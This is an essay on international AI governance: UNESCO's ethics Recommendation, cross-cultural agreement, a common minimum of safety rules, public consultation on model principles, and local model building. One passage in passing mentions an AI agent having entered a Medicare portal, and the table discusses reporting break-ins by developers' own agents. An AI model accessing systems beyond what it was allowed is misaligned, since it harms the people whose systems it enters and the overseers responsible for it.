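UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges that AI can disrupt local ethical standards and that poorer countries have had too little part in the debate. It leaves individuals and groups free to define a good quality of life, as long as nobody's human rights suffer, and respects some people's wish not to take part in every new technology. It asks governments to check that training data do not reinforce cultural inequalities, especially in regions where data are scarce, and to respect Indigenous peoples' control of their own data. Its chapter on culture also asks governments to study how translation tools and voice assistants affect endangered languages and dialects.

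Governments should take local custom and religion into account, but human rights apply everywhere and come first. A government could therefore let a chatbot give religious advice about marriage, but it could not use tradition to excuse a lending model that discriminated against women.

Some other provisions are surprisingly firm. Governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and a human should make the final decision in matters of life and death. China adopted this text despite the police surveillance in Xinjiang that Human Rights Watch had described two years earlier. The drafters did not define mass surveillance, so a government can describe its system as counterterrorism and claim to comply.

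The members also agreed that governments should assess the ethical impact of AI systems, develop testable international safety standards, and provide redress for harm across borders. They agreed to this nearly five years before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, but Australia could not enforce the Recommendation.

### What the readiness assessments show

UNESCO promised to help governments find out how prepared they were, and in 2023 it published a method for doing so. National teams answer questions about their country's laws, society and culture, economy, education and technical infrastructure. By 2025 roughly 70 countries had started or finished an assessment. Chile finished first, and in May 2024 its government updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. Chile might have done this anyway, but the assessment gave its officials a list of gaps to work from.

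The assessments mainly measure what a government can do. A country could have a data protection law, good universities and a national strategy while the chatbots its people use work badly in its minority languages. A government that mistreats a minority is also unlikely to report this in an assessment it helps write.

The Recommendation has been more useful as a starting point for regions. Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted a declaration and a roadmap for 2026–2027 in Santo Domingo in June, according to EIN Presswire's *Caribbean Voices Shape the Future of Ethical AI at Regional Summit* (2026). Jamaica's technology minister, Andrew Wheatley, wants the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) to base a shared framework on the Recommendation, which all CARICOM members have adopted. He argued that one CARICOM position would carry more weight than 15 separate ones, according to Jamaica Information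 Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026).

At the UN's Geneva meeting in July, the co-chair of one session told delegates that the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to the UN transcript.

### Shared words with different meanings

In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena showed why principles alone settle little by analysing 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness or justice in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

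Jobin and colleagues found much less agreement on what the guidelines meant by these words. Some writers took fairness to mean removing bias from a system, while others took it to mean letting people appeal against its decisions or giving more people access to AI. A bank that removed the bias from its lending model, but refused to hear appeals and ignored villages without a branch, would meet only the first of these definitions. Principles can also conflict. Developers may need more data about a minority to reduce bias against it, while members of that minority may want to keep that data private.

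The guidelines were also a poor sample of world opinion. About 40% came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had produced any of its own. The wording may be similar partly because writers in rich countries read each other's work.

### Agreement on practice without the same reasons

People can also agree on a practice while disagreeing about the reasons for it. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) bases its case for cooperation on this possibility. The paper draws on a workshop of scholars from Britain, China and Japan, and focuses on relations between East Asia and the West.

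They see mistrust as one of the biggest barriers. Workshop participants knew of meetings about Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese people. In 2019 a senior State Department official described China as America's first great-power competitor that was "not Caucasian". Remarks like this encourage people to treat a political rivalry as a clash of civilisations.

Some of the mistrust comes from misunderstandings. Western commentators often described China's social credit system as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens, when it was a collection of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud or local corruption. Widely quoted American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Chinese observers tended to assume the whole West was like the United States and overlooked Europe's stricter privacy rules. Language makes the problem worse on the Western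 side, because few Western researchers can read Chinese, while most Chinese researchers can read English.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements, for example about what individuals owe the state, would remain even if everyone were well informed. Better information can also make a dispute worse. Someone who learned that Chinese social credit was less sweeping than they had feared might also learn how thoroughly the police watched Uyghurs.

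For the disagreements that remain, they turn to the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how a free society could be stable when its citizens held incompatible religious and moral beliefs. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor applied this idea to human rights. He argued that Buddhists and Western liberals can both find grounds for the same rights, even though they have very different views of the individual's place in the universe.

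Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only because it can't win. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other on these terms, and either side might have stopped once it was strong enough to defeat the other. The distinction applies well to AI treaties. A ban on helping people make biological weapons could survive a change in the balance of power, because hardly any tradition approves of deliberately spreading disease. A limit on training frontier models would be closer to a truce, since the United States or China might drop it as soon as it expected to win the AI race.

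Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, objected in 2009 that norms which everyone can accept for their own reasons may be too thin to mean anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that support from several traditions makes a norm more robust. Both can be right, depending on how specific the norm is. Everyone can accept that AI should respect dignity because each reader understands dignity differently, which is the problem Jobin and colleagues found. But a rule that developers must report a break-in by their own AI agent within 72 hours means much the same in Jakarta and Oslo, even if people there disagree about why it matters.

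They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that states can agree without sharing fundamental values, but this example counts against their argument because no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

Rawls designed the idea of overlapping consensus for citizens of a single democracy. He expected different peoples to share less, so in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he proposed a shorter list of basic rights for relations between them, one that decent but non-liberal societies could accept. The list included freedom from slavery and some freedom of conscience, but not equal political rights.

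### Whether global rules are Western rules

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue that AI can continue colonial relations of power long after the colonies became independent. Companies send poorly paid data-labelling work to poorer countries and test systems where the law protects people less. The British firm Cambridge Analytica, for example, worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before its methods caused a scandal in Britain and the United States. Mohamed and colleagues see the same pattern in governance, since rich countries write most of the guidelines and present them as global. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

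Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how AI ethics carries over between cultures, said that widely used frameworks assume particular ideas of harm, fairness and appropriate behaviour, and can override local legal and cultural systems. They also blamed unequal opportunities to take part and institutions that make the frameworks hard to adapt.

The usual reply is that human rights are not exclusively Western. The Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik were among the main drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and India's Hansa Mehta had "all men" changed to "all human beings". UNESCO had also surveyed thinkers from several traditions during the drafting, and the French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that they agreed on the rights but not on the reasons for them. People outside the West also use these rights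 against their own governments. In 2017, India's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right, in a case that arose from the national identity database.

This reply is strong, because the UN had only 58 members in 1948 and most of Africa was still under colonial rule. But it is incomplete, because in 1993 171 states reaffirmed in Vienna that human rights are universal, while accepting that national and regional differences matter. UNESCO used a similar formula for AI.

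Privacy is a universal right, but there may be good ways to protect it other than Europe's. European law mostly protects individuals, whereas a Māori community may regard recordings of its elders as belonging to the whole community, so that no single speaker can sign them away. The decolonial criticism is more convincing about details like this, and about who chooses them, than about the basic rights.

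*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) proposes that cultures develop values together, partly through conflict. It rejects the two usual ways of handling culture, relativism and inclusion. Relativism treats each culture's ethics as beyond comparison, which leads to stalemate, and inclusion often means that organisers tolerate other cultures' views without learning from them. If values were developed together, the Māori idea of collective control over data, for example, could improve privacy law elsewhere. But regulators also need a procedure for conflicts that do not end.

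### A common minimum

One such procedure is to agree on a short list of safety rules and leave everything else to countries, regions or communities. This follows the principle of subsidiarity and is roughly what the UN proposed at Bridgetown. According to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026), António Guterres said there that the countries most exposed to AI's risks should help shape decisions instead of only adapting to them. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks can appear wherever someone uses AI without understanding the local context, not only from frontier models, so a common minimum cannot replace local testing.

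We can decide what belongs in the minimum by asking whether a failure could seriously harm people abroad who cannot avoid it, and whether people with different values could support the same practice. Some rules also belong there because the victims cannot rely on their own government to protect them. The table applies these tests to six rules.

| Rule | Agree internationally | Decide locally | Main dispute |
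|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen design | Models must not help people make biological weapons | How to license laboratories | Which scientists get exceptions |
| Incident reporting | What to report, to whom and how fast | When to tell the public | Whether banned speech is an incident |
| Shutdown powers | Developers must be able to stop their own systems | When to stop using a system at home | Whether a host state may cut off foreigners |
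| Political speech | Companies must disclose government restrictions | Election and defamation law | Whether a government may ban criticism of itself |
| Religious content | No incitement to violence against believers or non-believers | Most other content | Blasphemy and leaving a religion |
| Family advice | No help with abuse | Most other advice | Physical punishment and arranged marriage |

Pathogen design is the easiest case for shared rules, because a disease can cross any border. Nearly all countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 appeal, names engineered pandemics among the dangers of AI and asks governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, a deadline they will almost certainly miss. Scientists from China and the West have agreed on such limits more easily. They have met several times since 2023, in a series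 that Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes, and in Beijing in 2024 they included help with weapons of mass destruction among their red lines. But a model that refuses all questions about dangerous viruses would also refuse legitimate questions from a Congolese scientist studying Ebola. If American companies decide which scientists to trust, they may recognise a laboratory in Boston more readily than one in Kinshasa.

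Incident reporting works only if the reports are comparable and reach the victims. Governments would still disagree over what counts as a safety incident; a Chinese regulator might include a chatbot's criticism of the Communist Party. A shared definition should therefore cover events such as unauthorised access, injury or loss of control, and exclude opinions a chatbot expresses.

"Shutdown powers" covers several powers. Almost everyone can agree that a developer should be able to stop its own agents. Barbados can decide by itself when to stop using a foreign model, as Mia Mottley wants. But Washington's decision to take Claude Fable 5 away from users in other countries was local only from an American point of view. A shared rule could require notice of such shutdowns and protect essential services.

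**Political speech** is the hardest area for shared rules, because the government usually makes the "local choice" and the people it silences live under its rule. International law protects freedom of expression, but China has signed the main treaty without ratifying it. Exported models also carry propaganda and censorship into other countries. Countries might at least agree to make companies disclose which government's restrictions a model follows, so that a user in Kenya could tell when a model was avoiding a subject because of a Chinese or American rule.

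Religious content has mostly local effects, so Indonesia and Brazil can regulate it differently. Indonesia officially recognises six religions, but some of its people follow much older local beliefs. In 2017 its Constitutional Court ruled that they could record those beliefs on their identity documents. If the religion ministry alone chose who trained an Indonesian chatbot, it might leave out followers of these beliefs.

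Arguably, families rather than states should decide what advice chatbots give about family life. Most cultures can accept that a chatbot should not help a parent to injure a child, but they disagree about which punishments are acceptable. More than 60 countries ban all physical punishment of children, while many others allow parents to smack them. Every UN member has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child except the United States, whose companies make the most widely used chatbots. Guterres's child safety pledge could be the basis for a narrower rule about the products themselves, which families who disagree about smacking could all support. 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* reports that he called for independent testing before AI reaches children, and that most children in a survey said AI should never be manipulative.

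### What wider membership costs

The trade-off between breadth and depth also applies to a common minimum, because each extra government can object. Suppose all governments must agree to a clause, and each independently has a 99% chance of accepting it. The chance that they all accept is 82% with 20 governments and 14% with 193. In practice, governments often object to the same clauses, so the chance falls less steeply, but negotiators still have to drop or soften whatever the most reluctant members dislike.

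UNESCO's members kept some strong clauses by making all the clauses voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but the EU has only 27 member states. A common set of minimum rules would have to be short to be both binding and widely adopted, and even then the United States and China might stay out.

Governments also do not speak for every culture within their borders. This is a weakness of the World AI Cooperation Organization's view of diversity as respect for each state's sovereignty, and of any other agreement that only governments negotiate. A common minimum can require states not to persecute minorities, but it does not give those minorities a say in how AI should treat them.

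### Asking the public

Several developers have asked the public directly what principles AI models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles that a developer uses to train an AI model. Participants in the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them.

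The organisers looked for statements supported across groups of people who had voted in similar ways. Their software scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agreed with it. For example, one group might make up 80% of participants and another 20%. If 90% of the large group and 40% of the small one support a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 70% of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The method therefore stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one, but it doesn't protect a culture with too few participants to form its own group.

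About half of the public's ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, but split over whether AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so the organisers left that question out. Anthropic then trained a research model on the resulting principles. The model did about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on the company's constitution, and showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic acted on the exercise, but it chose what to adopt, and only Americans took part.

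Other exercises have been more international. Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss questions such as whether chatbots should remember past conversations. Most accepted this if the company told users. In 2025 OpenAI compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people from 19 countries, and changed some of the rules. The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations with about 1,000 people at a time from more than 70 countries. Developers can use the published results but have no duty to follow them.

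A global citizens' assembly would choose its members by lottery and give them more time to learn and argue. A 2021 global assembly on climate change had 100 members and presented its conclusions at the UN climate summit, where governments were free to ignore them. An assembly on AI would have the same weakness unless governments or companies promised in advance to adopt its proposals or publicly explain why they hadn't.

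The assembly would also be too small to include every culture. If organisers drew 100 people at random from the world's population, the chance of including anyone from Laos would be only 9%. With 1,000 people it would be about 60%, but one Lao participant could hardly represent the country's 50 ethnic groups. Assemblies are better suited to setting the common minimum, where organisers look for what most people share, than to deciding how a chatbot should talk to Hmong families.

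### Building models locally

A community that wants AI to reflect its own way of life may do better to build or adapt a model itself. In New Zealand, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, asked the public to read phrases aloud and collected about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language, without needing a government to negotiate on the community's behalf. It has refused to give the data to large technology companies, and lets others use the data only under a licence meant to benefit Māori.

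Most projects are larger and depend on a state. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, including Lao. It trained the first versions from scratch but has since adapted open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Adapting a model is much cheaper, though the result may keep some of the original developers' assumptions. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which they trained from scratch on text in more than 1,000 languages, about 40% of it not in English.

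Training such a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token of text. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is over six times the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> suggested in the proposal for MAGIC, the world laboratory, and in MIRI's draft treaty. Strict global limits on training could therefore ban the kind of project that gives a country the most control over its own AI, even if the model is far behind the frontier. Adapting an existing model would usually still be legal. AI Singapore made one version of SEA-LION by training an existing model with 9 billion parameters on another 200 billion tokens, which takes about 10<sup>22</sup> operations by the same formula.

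Wedgwood and colleagues tested Arabic, Hindi and Russian models and found that local models do not automatically reflect local values more closely. Local models can also be less safe if a small team has no money to test them. The common minimum should therefore apply to them too, and richer countries could pay for the tests.

### Sharing chips in a region

Many countries could not afford even modest training runs alone. The regional chip pools proposed at Bridgetown would spread the cost, but so far they are only an idea. Xinhua reported that participants wanted governments, businesses and charities to set up the pools together. Money might come from the $3 billion fund that Guterres described in February as less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*).

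A shared pool of chips could achieve a lot for much less than that. If CARICOM's 15 members shared 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, training a model like the larger Apertus would occupy all of them for about six months. Adapting a model on the scale of SEA-LION would take less than eight hours, so the pool could make a version for every member within five days. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $30 million, or 1% of the fund Guterres wants. Buildings, electricity and staff would cost extra.

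Caribbean countries adapting models are likely to run short of data and engineers before they run short of chips. Wheatley said many speech systems do not recognise Caribbean English and Creole, and people speak Creole far more than they write it. Mottley asked for diverse datasets and worker training as well as infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*.

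The pool would depend on American chips, so the US government could add the region to the countries that need a licence for them. The pool's members would also have to decide who could use it. If only governments could apply, a minority such as the Garifuna of Belize, who have their own language, would need a ministry's approval. Reserving a tenth of the pool's time for communities would allow more than 100 adaptations a year and leave the rest for governments. The Garifuna would still have to supply the recordings and texts, and could decide, as Te Hiku Media did, who else may use them.
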